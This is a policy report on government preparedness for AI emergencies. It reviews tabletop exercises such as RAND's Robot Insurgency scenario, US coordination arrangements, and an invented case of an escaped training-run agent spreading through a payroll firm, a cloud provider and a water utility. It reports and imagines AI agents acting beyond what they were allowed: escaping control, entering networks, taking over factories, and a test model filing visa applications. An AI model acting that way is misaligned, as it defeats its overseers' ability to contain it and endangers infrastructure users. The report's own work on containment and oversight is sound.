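Supplies of food, medicine and power affect whether officials would dare to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will authorise drastic containment only if they believe society can survive it. A president who expected a network shutdown to empty the shops within a week might hesitate until it was too late. In the calculation, halving the cost of a needless suspension halves the expected cost of stopping now. Preparation that keeps services running therefore makes a real emergency easier to contain, even though it does not affect the AI system.

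Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicine and backup electricity. He thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Losing power is the most dangerous, since life-sustaining medical equipment depends on it. He adds that cold countries would be especially vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter. He says little about how much food or medicine a country should store, or what that would cost.

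He presents this preparation as politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be right, because stored food and spare generating capacity are also useful in a storm or a war. But he also writes that no state has acted on the research about feeding people after a catastrophe, so even the easiest item on his list has proved difficult so far. Preparing for the shutdown of a model served to customers is much cheaper. Mondaq recommends that businesses keep manual procedures or a second AI supplier ready, and test them. A second supplier would not help if an order covered both companies' models, so a hospital would still need the manual procedure.

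Making shutdowns less disruptive might also tempt officials to order more of them. A minister who knows that every hospital can manage for two days without its AI systems will worry less about being wrong, and may ask for less evidence. Those two days would still be difficult for the hospitals, and a patient could be harmed during a shutdown that turned out to be unnecessary.

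## What have exercises shown?

The main published exercises on AI emergencies have been tabletop exercises, in which participants only discuss what they would do. This makes them cheaper than functional exercises, in which people carry out the tasks they would face in an emergency. For example, a hospital that expects to manage for two days without its AI systems can test this by turning them off for a morning and working by hand.

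### What a tabletop exercise can establish

Discussion-based exercises are good at revealing real gaps in a government's preparedness, even though the emergencies are fictional. For example, a facilitator might ask which official can order a cloud company to disconnect a customer and find that nobody in the room knows.

A tabletop exercise is weak evidence that a plan would work. If Australian officials had rehearsed the Medicare breach this way, someone playing OpenAI would have announced that the company had emailed Services Australia, and the facilitator would probably have moved on to the agency's reply. Officials would have needed to send a real test message to discover that nobody was reading the mailbox promptly.

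An exercise also cannot show how likely an emergency is or how an AI system would behave in one, because the organisers decide both in advance. Repeating the exercise helps only a little. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise about possible AI futures, over four years. They report, among other patterns, that races between AI developers were destabilising. The games are decent evidence of how people play under those rules, but real governments will behave the same way only if the rules resemble the world, and running more games would not show whether they do.

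### CISA's exercise and its playbook

On 13 June 2024 CISA held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. HSToday, a homeland security news site, describes it as the US government's first such exercise with private companies. More than 50 specialists practised sharing information and coordinating their response to a cyber incident involving an AI system. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department.

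CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, which is standard practice for such exercises according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). An agency official said only that it concerned "threats we are seeing now". Secrecy is reasonable because a public list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether anybody fixed them.

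CISA wanted the exercise to help it write a playbook, and it planned a second exercise with companies that build AI into critical infrastructure. The second exercise took place in September 2024 and simulated an incident in the financial sector. CISA published the resulting AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. It sets out what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and what the agency does with the information.

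Among public exercises on AI emergencies, these two have the clearest connection to a finished document. The document is mainly a guide to sharing information, so a duty officer dealing with an escaped agent would learn from it whom to notify but very little about how to stop the agent.

### RAND's invented meetings of the National Security Council

RAND has run "hundreds" of simulations about the aftermath of a crisis involving advanced AI, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, though people dispute the definition.) The simulations use an older format. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* explains that researchers used it to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to attacks on information systems.

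In the published scenarios, players act as members of the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The players need no preparation. They hear about a crisis, discuss what to recommend, and then learn how it has changed, usually for the worse. Notetakers record the judgements the discussion depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the playbooks they thought somebody should write.

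Robot Insurgency is the scenario closest to a loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began in spring 2025. Players first learn that a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

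### Where the players disagreed

Players' recommendations depended above all on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent had launched it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before the agent spread further. Because a president could hardly do both at once, players looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

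The players also ran into practical questions that nobody could answer. All four groups doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the machines at risk. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure first but had no list of it, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Once they knew that they faced rogue AI agents, every group wanted to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one session, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks the government would need to coordinate a shutdown or counterattack.

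Two groups debated the public's role, and neither reached a consensus. Some players thought civilians might have to help, even by destroying robots and other connected machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment that responders needed.

Players gave priority to three capabilities:

- fast analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, probably with help from AI companies, because most of the expertise is there;
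- critical infrastructure that could survive such an attack, with secure communications and backup systems;
- a detailed response plan, written beforehand, for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down.

They said the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities that such a plan would require. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue agents had spread as far as in the story.

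### How far to trust the findings

The finding about attribution has held up well. When agents attacked Hugging Face nine months after RAND published the report, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first whose agents they were. The players' pessimism is weak evidence of how they would have managed an agent that was still in one data centre, because the agents in the scenario had already spread worldwide by the time anybody identified them.

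The players' backgrounds also matter. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Nine of the 12 players in the third session were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials. These different groups asked for much the same things, which is reassuring, but they all heard nearly the same story, and four sessions are very few. Even if only 47 per cent of all such groups would raise a particular concern, there would be about a one in 20 chance that four groups chosen at random would all raise it.

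Players can also ask for a capability without giving anything up for it. To address part of this problem, Smith and colleagues planned to rerun the scenario and give players some of what earlier groups had wanted, such as rapid attribution. If those players still made the same decisions, the capability would probably matter less than the earlier groups thought.

### Other crises in the RAND series

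Two more RAND scenarios concern crises in which no AI system has escaped. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who worried more about safety would have given up part of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Both groups wanted the government to be able to check a company's technical claims for itself, which it would also need to do if a developer reported an escaped model.

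RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, and the campaign grows into physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to establish who was responsible in time to act. They also noticed that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the systems involved. Many of the players were law students, academics or RAND researchers, so the sessions are more useful for raising the question of how state officials would cope than for answering it.

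### Two invented pandemics

The largest published set of RAND sessions dealt with biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a global pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

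Participants disagreed about whether AI strengthens existing biological threats or fundamentally changes them. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restricting models would require a government to have legal power over developers, while focusing on potential misusers would mostly be work for the police and intelligence services. The other disputes were about what should trigger retaliation and how much scientific and commercial progress to sacrifice for security.

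The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to track the spread of dangerous capabilities and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. The proposed playbooks would apply these tools to the disputed questions. Early warning would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.

In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and the Munich Security Conference held a similar exercise for 14 senior figures from government, industry and research. In the scenario, extremists posing as a biotechnology start-up use AI tools to engineer a virus that eventually kills 60 million people. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario in detail and recommends national institutes for AI safety and security, a global platform for sharing good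 practice, and research into safeguards for biological AI tools.

The scenario in the Munich exercise has three steps, with 821 deaths by the first, 9,715 four weeks later, and about 60 million a year after that. Nearly all the deaths therefore occur between the second and third discussions, when participants have no decisions to make. The organisers were mainly interested in prevention, but this gap would be a serious flaw in a test of a response plan.

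Severance and colleagues' first finding is that the scenario is plausible. This may be true, but an exercise can't establish it, because the designers wrote the scenario before anybody discussed it. The finding is better understood as the opinion of a small group of well-qualified people.

### Exercises with officials in Europe, Canada and Malaysia

The players in three European exercises were closer to the people who would have to respond. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated AI emergency. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The organisers aimed to help senior officials engage with the risks, so an exercise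 could succeed without changing any plans.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but describes its findings as preliminary.

The Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia proposed a tabletop exercise on cyber incidents with the country's security sector to find out whether officials would recognise their responsibilities in a crisis or whether bureaucracy and uncertainty would hinder them (ISIS Malaysia, 2026). Planners for AI emergencies need to ask the same question, particularly where every ministry uses its own digital systems.

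Governments may also have held exercises that they have not announced. The table covers the published ones that deal with AI.

| Exercise | Sessions and participants | Length of each session | Invented emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, Reston, June 2024 | 1 session, more than 50 people | 4 hours | Cyber incident involving an AI system |
| NTI and Munich Security Conference, February 2025 | 1 session, 14 people | Not given | Pandemic that extremists start with the help of AI |
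| CIGI and Privy Council Office, Canada, spring 2025 | 1 session, number of people not given | A full day | AI threats to national security |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency, 2025 | 4 sessions, 50 people | 2 hours | Cyberattack by rogue AI agents |
| RAND, Two Moonshots, report of October 2025 | 6 sessions, number of people not given | 2 hours | Race with China to build AGI |
| RAND, Societal Warfare, June 2025 to April 2026 | 7 sessions, number of people not given | 2 hours | Chinese influence campaign and attacks on AI infrastructure |
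| RAND, Viral Uplift, report of April 2026 | 10 sessions, 119 people | 2 hours | Accidental release of a virus designed with AI |
| RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila, report of July 2026 | 3 sessions, 15 to 20 people each | Not given | AI-enabled crisis |

Busy ministers can attend short exercises more easily, but these exercises leave out much of what goes wrong in a long emergency, such as OpenAI overlooking a model version in July. A two-hour discussion is also unlikely to show whether the night shift knows what the day shift has switched off.

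### What the companies rehearse

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report, found that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through catastrophe scenarios in October 2026. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. But they were mainly preparing for the public and political revolt that would follow. They assumed that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut AI down, and much of their planning involved trying to educate members of Congress first.

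An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company runs "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and treats none of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. A company may reasonably prepare for hostile legislation, but a government would learn more if the company rehearsed how it would stop its system and whom it would call.

The companies do have such preparations. Future of Life Institute's *Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, recorded that Anthropic's safety policy provided for incident readiness exercises. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to the institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI stated that it had formal response plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents, and could quickly withdraw a model update worldwide. OpenAI had already done so with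 an update that made a chatbot too flattering.

Seven months later, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert about a test run and advised that there was no need to stop it. Withdrawing a released product is different from stopping agents inside a test, so OpenAI may have demonstrated the wrong ability. The company's statement was true, but it was not evidence that OpenAI could contain its own agents.

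### Did the findings change any plan?

Clarke set out his idea of "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). His cases include plans for surviving a nuclear war, evacuating the area around the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, and cleaning up a huge oil spill off Alaska. In each case, organisations described a task nobody had ever done as a larger version of a familiar one. The plans helped persuade regulators and the public that the danger was under control, and many of the planners probably believed what they wrote.

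The grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez in March 1989 tested the Alaskan plan. Under the plan, equipment was supposed to reach a spill within about five hours. But workers had unloaded the barge meant to carry it because the barge needed repairs, and the equipment took about 14 hours to arrive. An unannounced drill that week would have taken a day's work and uncovered the problem.

An exercise can also make an unrealistic plan look workable. In 1986 federal officials evaluated a drill of the Shoreham evacuation plan in which stand-ins played state and county officials, because the real ones had refused to take part. Such a drill can show that the plan would run smoothly if the county cooperated, but the county's refusal to cooperate was the plan's main flaw. The RAND sessions in which junior analysts played cabinet secretaries have a milder version of this weakness, though RAND presents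 them as research and does not claim that they prove anyone is ready.

There is little public evidence that the AI exercises have changed how a government would respond. CISA's playbook is a partial exception, but the exercises' findings are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which passages address problems that players had in Reston. Smith and colleagues, who reported in October 2025 that players wanted a detailed response plan, listed further exercises and a synthesis of the results as next steps. RAND has no power to rewrite a government's plans, however, and officials may have acted on the findings without saying so. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes its purpose more modestly, as adding structured feedback to a field that is still largely speculative.

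The best argument for holding exercises anyway is that few other methods expose a fantasy document before an emergency. People seldom notice from reading a plan that its telephone numbers are out of date or that two departments are counting on the same four specialists, but they discover such problems when they try to use it. The Robot Insurgency sessions were fairly successful by this standard, because players who looked for a plan found that they didn't have one.

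Governments could learn more from exercises by testing a written plan as well as collecting participants' suggestions. An organiser might ring a developer's emergency number at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach an engineer who can stop a training run. The call would cost almost nothing and would rehearse the escalation protocols that Somani and colleagues recommend. The organiser could then give a duty officer one hour to find out who at a named cloud company can disconnect a customer. Repeating both tests three months later and comparing the times would help show whether anyone had acted on the findings.

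Somebody must then be responsible for closing each gap, since a rehearsal alone did not save New Orleans. Departments also have a reason to choose easy scenarios, because failing an exercise is embarrassing and avoiding that failure harms nobody. A government could reduce that temptation without helping attackers by publishing each weakness after fixing it, along with the number it has yet to fix.

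A plan also needs testing on how to decide which department should take charge. RAND's format doesn't test this, because the facilitators assigned every player a role, with the National Security Advisor as chair.

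## Who would be in charge in the United States?

As of early December 2026, the US government had apparently not named anyone to direct its response to an AI emergency. It had a ten-year-old plan for large cyberattacks, several agencies that would each do part of the work, and a task force that had until mid-February to decide how the government should handle AI. Anyone asking who would lead the response to an escaped AI agent had to infer the answer from these.

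### What was missing in 2024

In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues looked for weaknesses at three points: whether the government would learn of a threat, whether the news would reach someone senior, and whether that person could act on it.

In two of the three scenarios, the developer's staff are among the first to see the danger. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. But if engineers noticed halfway through training, outside any formal test, that a model could help design a weapon, the company did not have to tell anyone. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended even the duty to report test results.

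If news did reach the government, the first official to hear it might not have passed it on. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see the problem. An AI system that speeds up AI research doesn't sound like a threat to national security the way a stolen warhead does.

For the loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to halt development of the system within 48 hours, secure its weights and bring AI and national security experts together. They did not say which agency should halt development. They left later steps to the president and senior advisers, but thought the United States would probably nationalise AI development and seek an arrangement with other key countries, above all China. They saw few options once weights had been stolen or openly released, so for those scenarios they concentrated on prevention.

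Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency preparedness office, modelled on the White House office that Congress created for pandemics after COVID-19. It would write plans, forecast dangerous capabilities, keep in touch with developers and alert the president. The plans might include simple flowcharts and the contact details of officials at AI and computing companies. They did not propose that the office command a response. They also wanted AI included in the National Preparedness System, through which federal agencies assess the worst hazards and what they would need to cope with them. However, FEMA's 2023 report had found significant gaps in that system's planning, exercises and coordination for emergencies in general.

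### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned several jobs in incident response but did not put anybody in charge of an emergency. NIST, with its testing centre CAISI (now CAISSI), was to work with industry so that standards and response teams took account of AI. CISA's playbooks, which federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, were to cover AI systems and require an agency's security chief to consult its chief AI officer and CAISI. The defence and homeland security departments and the intelligence director's office were to encourage people to share information about weaknesses in AI systems. Homeland Security was also to set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats.

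NIST has done a fair amount of its share. It held a workshop in May 2026 and wrote the October guidance for developers with CISA and the NSA. The government also created "Gold Eagle", a group that brings AI developers together with providers of essential services. Verdict reports that it followed an executive order of 2 June, and that its members will share information about software weaknesses found by advanced AI systems and coordinate their responses. Gold Eagle could be valuable when a model discovers a flaw in every bank's software, but it is less obviously the right group to respond to an AI agent that is already exploiting the flaw.

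Other measures from the same month dealt mostly with human adversaries. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum that directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of AI models.

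### CNAS's case for CAISI

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends making CAISI the government's centre of technical expertise on AI, designating it "interagency lead for AI risks" and funding it properly. The paper praises the Action Plan as a foundation but calls it a "high-level blueprint" that leaves open who would have the authority to carry it out.

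The argument starts from the premise that a handful of companies hold most of the expertise in advanced AI, so the government is always catching up. The companies lack national security expertise and have no commercial reason to manage risks in the national interest. They share some information voluntarily, but CNAS expects them to share less as openness becomes more expensive, and wants a plan ready to make testing and disclosure compulsory if that happens. A well-funded CAISI would at least give the government people who could understand what developers told them.

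CNAS also gives officials two reasons not to wait for better evidence. Safeguards take time to build, so a government that starts after the threat has appeared will probably be too late. A disaster could also turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power. The second reason was well suited to an administration that wanted to speed up AI development.

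CNAS lists the proposal for CAISI among measures for "situational awareness", meaning the ability to spot and understand risks, not as a way to put CAISI in command of emergencies. Its recommendations on incident response aim to connect the many agencies that would have to work together. They include regular exercises, reviews after each incident, and AI companies' help in updating CISA's playbooks. Contingency planning comes under a third heading, policy, alongside a working group that the White House science office and the National Security Council would lead jointly. Under this scheme, a duty officer would know whom to ask about a model, but it is less clear who would settle a dispute between two departments at night, particularly as the working group would have two leaders.

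### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on controlling their models. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
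- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce.

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four runs CISA, the FBI or NIST.

The announcement did not explain what authority the Force would have, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out, and nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The companies promised in the accord to adopt four layers of controls and audits, including checks by an outside firm and by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, said the Force would look at existing law and at what Congress could do. His model was finance, where regulators had worked with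 the industry to develop ways to measure risk.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end on 12 February 2027. (Counting from the announcement gives 1 February.) The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, but it agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

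The leaders have divided up the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Kupor has promised contingency plans across agencies. His plans could come close to what Wasil and colleagues asked for, provided they include a lead for each kind of emergency and someone keeps the telephone numbers up to date.

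According to Stan, the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned all AI companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The warning may well have led companies to report incidents sooner, since few of them want a quarrel with the White House, but reporting late would not have broken any of the Force's rules.

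The Justice Department then set up its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that a memorandum of 13 October created it and the department announced it on 5 November. The task force organises the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, keeps investigations by different offices from conflicting, and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The FBI and the National Security Division have representatives on it. Two officials who report to the attorney general lead it, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

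Its stated targets are foreign states, international criminals, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. An AI agent acting without anyone's instructions fits none of these categories, though its developer might if prosecutors decided that releasing the agent broke the law.

### How the government responds to a cyberattack

Until the Force produces something else, officials dealing with an escaped agent would probably turn to the arrangements for cyberattacks. These go back to a directive that President Obama issued in July 2016, after a run of foreign attacks on American companies. The directive divides the federal response into three parts:

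- the Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, investigates the attack and pursues whoever is behind it;
- the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps the victims to protect and repair their systems;
- the office of the director of national intelligence gathers and analyses intelligence about the threat.

The victim remains responsible for its own network. For a serious incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The group doesn't alter any agency's authority, so its members can agree on a plan but can't order one another to follow it.

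Officials rate the seriousness of a cyberattack on a six-level scale. According to Associated Press' *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016), level three, "orange", covers attacks likely to affect public health or safety, the economy, national security or other American interests, and triggers a high-level federal response. Level five, "black", means an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

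In November 2026 Newsweek reported that the United States had drawn up plans for a black-level attack. Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* identifies the plan as the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016, which is public and mostly old. CISA published a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025, and Matthews still calls it a draft. It describes how agencies would coordinate in any major incident, with black as the top of the scale. The agencies appear to keep their familiar roles, judging by a passage of the Newsweek article quoted in Snyder's *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan For A Catastrophic Level 5*. The FBI investigates and counters the threat, CISA gives technical help, and intelligence officials analyse the threat. Snyder, a blogger, asks how these people would talk to one another if the power were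 out. RAND's players had a similar worry about the telephone networks.

The scale measures harm or expected harm, as Services Australia did when it gave the Medicare breach a low rating. An AI agent that has entered a dozen networks and damaged nothing might therefore rate a one or a two. Officials could rate it higher because of what might follow, but somebody would first have to explain to them why they should.

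### An agent in three companies' networks

Suppose an AI agent from a developer's training run is active on the computers of a payroll company in Ohio, a cloud provider in Texas and a water utility in Pennsylvania. Nobody told it to access them, and its developer hasn't noticed. The case is invented, but the roles described in this section are real, as far as they are public.

At 08:30 the payroll company finds administrator accounts it didn't create. It assumes a ransomware gang is at work and calls the nearest FBI office. At 10:00 the water utility finds a strange program on a server and reports it to CISA. At 11:15 the developer's engineers discover that the agent has been using the cloud provider's machines without the provider noticing. They report a control incident to CAISSI, as the October guidance suggests.

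By noon, three agencies have one report each. One has filed its report as a crime, another as a fault at a utility, and the third as a malfunctioning AI system. Michael's reporting system might one day bring such reports together, but it is meant for AI companies, and two of these three came from victims who had no reason to think AI was involved.

None of the reports appears to describe a level three incident, because there has been no damage so far. The 2016 directive also lets agencies request a coordination group, so the response now depends on whether anyone at the FBI, CISA or CAISSI calls the others. Suppose someone does, and the group meets at 15:00.

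The FBI leads the response to the threat. In a ransomware case it would look for the gang, but here the threat is software whose owner has just asked for help. The FBI needs the developer's engineers to talk freely. The developer's lawyers know that the FBI sits on a task force that coordinates prosecutions and lawsuits over AI, so they may want to read every answer before it goes out. CISA would be easier to talk to, but it has less experience than CAISI of how companies train AI agents. CAISI's staff may be the only people in the government who can judge whether the agent's files contain a working copy of the model, although CAISI is a testing centre with no assigned role in the 2016 arrangements.

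At 17:00 the cloud provider finds that the machines the agent is using also run the water utility's remote pump controls. The FBI wants the provider to leave the machines on for a few hours so that investigators can collect evidence. CISA wants the provider to disconnect them now. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is responsible for the security of the water sector, wants the pumps to keep working until the utility has sent people to operate them by hand. Each request is reasonable, but the provider can't satisfy all three.

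| Decision | Who might make it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the three reports describe one incident | FBI, CISA or CAISSI | Which of them has to compare reports from victims with reports from developers |
| How serious it is | The agencies, on the six-level scale | Whether an agent that has done no damage but that nobody can stop counts as level three |
| Whether the files hold a working copy | CAISSI or the developer | Whether CAISSI has to provide staff at night, and who checks the developer's answer |
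| Whether to disconnect the machines | The cloud provider, on advice from the FBI, CISA and EPA | Who decides between them when their advice conflicts |
| What to tell the president and the public | National Security Council staff, the national cyber director or Clayton | Which of them takes precedence |

The disagreement over the pumps would have to go to the White House. National Security Council staff normally coordinate policy in a cyber emergency, but the national cyber director also has a claim to lead, and Clayton chairs a body that the president created specifically for AI. Under the 2016 directive, Clayton's office only supplies intelligence, and it has no general power to give orders to American companies. Any of the three could probably settle the matter with a phone call if the other two agreed to let them.

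Whoever decided would still be relying on the provider's goodwill, because Congress had not passed any of the shutdown bills. The FBI might be able to get a warrant to delete a runaway agent. In 2021 a judge allowed it to delete hackers' programs from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first. But the bureau would have to know which machines to name in the warrant, and a program that is still moving between machines is harder to delete than one that an intruder left behind.

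### One lead or several?

The president could have prevented much of this confusion by naming one person beforehand to take charge. The victims and the developer would have had the same number to call, and the argument about the pumps would have taken ten minutes. That person would also have been accountable afterwards, which tends to make people think more carefully.

Leaving the existing agencies to coordinate has worked tolerably in the past. The government formed a coordination group in December 2020, after Russian intelligence officers had used software from the company SolarWinds to enter federal departments. The intruders had been inside for months by then, so spending an afternoon deciding who should chair the group would have made little difference. Coordination takes time, and how much the delay matters depends on how fast the incident moves. If the number of copies of an AI agent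 doubles every day, as in the hypothetical fast incident, it grows by about 19 per cent during six hours of discussion, which is unwelcome but not disastrous. After three days of discussion, there would be eight times as many copies.

It's also hard to say who the single lead should be. CAISSI has the technical knowledge, but companies show it their models partly because NIST is not a regulator, and they might show it less if it could give them orders. CISA has responders and knows the infrastructure operators. The FBI has legal powers, but its habit of focusing on evidence for court could get in the way during an emergency. The president listens to Clayton, but many Americans would dislike seeing the head of the intelligence agencies direct work on private companies' computers. A new department would avoid these difficulties in the long run but add to them at first. The government moved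 FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and after Hurricane Katrina critics partly blamed the upheaval for the failed response.

A single lead can also be wrong with nobody in a position to object. In the invented case, the EPA's worry about the pumps was the one an AI specialist would have been most likely to miss. A lead suited to dealing with an escaped AI agent would also be a poor choice for a pandemic started with the help of AI, which the health authorities ought to manage. This favours naming a lead for each kind of emergency, as Mengesha and colleagues suggest, although somebody must then decide which kind of emergency it is.

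Oil spills offer a better precedent than cyberattacks. After the Exxon Valdez disaster, Congress passed a law in 1990 that requires the federal government to direct all public and private efforts against the most dangerous spills, while the company responsible does much of the work and pays for it. When BP's well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a Coast Guard admiral commanded the response with clear authority to overrule the company, and BP's engineers capped the well. Critics complained that officials depended on BP for equipment and even for information about how much oil was escaping. The government would depend on an AI developer in the same way, perhaps more so, and CNAS's plan to build up CAISI's expertise is a sensible response.

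Giving an official that kind of power over AI companies would take a new law, but Trump could name someone to settle disputes between federal agencies by directive, which is how Obama assigned the present roles. The Force could recommend this before its 120 days are up. The official would mostly have to be reachable, briefed and willing to choose between the FBI, CISA and the EPA, and wouldn't need to understand how a model works or run anyone's technical response.

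There would still be a gap before that official heard the news. American fire services handle the same problem by putting the first officer to reach a fire in command until someone more senior arrives and formally takes over. Under this rule, the FBI's Ohio office would have been in charge from 08:30 in the invented case. It would have been a strange choice to lead the response to an escaped AI agent, but it would have had a clear duty to find out who else had received a report.

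## What have China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and others put in place?

China, Britain, Australia and Japan have all written about AI incidents, but none appears to have published a full plan for a national AI emergency. Like the European Union, each has a mixture of laws, published plans, guidance and proposals. During an incident, officials can enforce laws and expect other departments to follow adopted plans, but companies can ignore guidance, and officials cannot use proposals that have not been adopted.

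### China's list and its four phases

In February 2025 China's leaders issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. It lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

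*China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, 2026) probably goes too far in describing China as the only country with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. Being on the list means that officials should watch for AI incidents and try to prevent them, but it doesn't specify who would phone a cloud company, or on what authority. Xi's call to establish a response system also suggests that China did not yet have one.

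The plan rests on a binding law, China's Emergency Response Law, which divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Emergency managers elsewhere usually separate prevention from preparedness and have no phase for monitoring. The Chinese version suits AI rather well because response and rebuilding can't start until someone notices the incident, and in the Medicare case nobody noticed the break-in for weeks.

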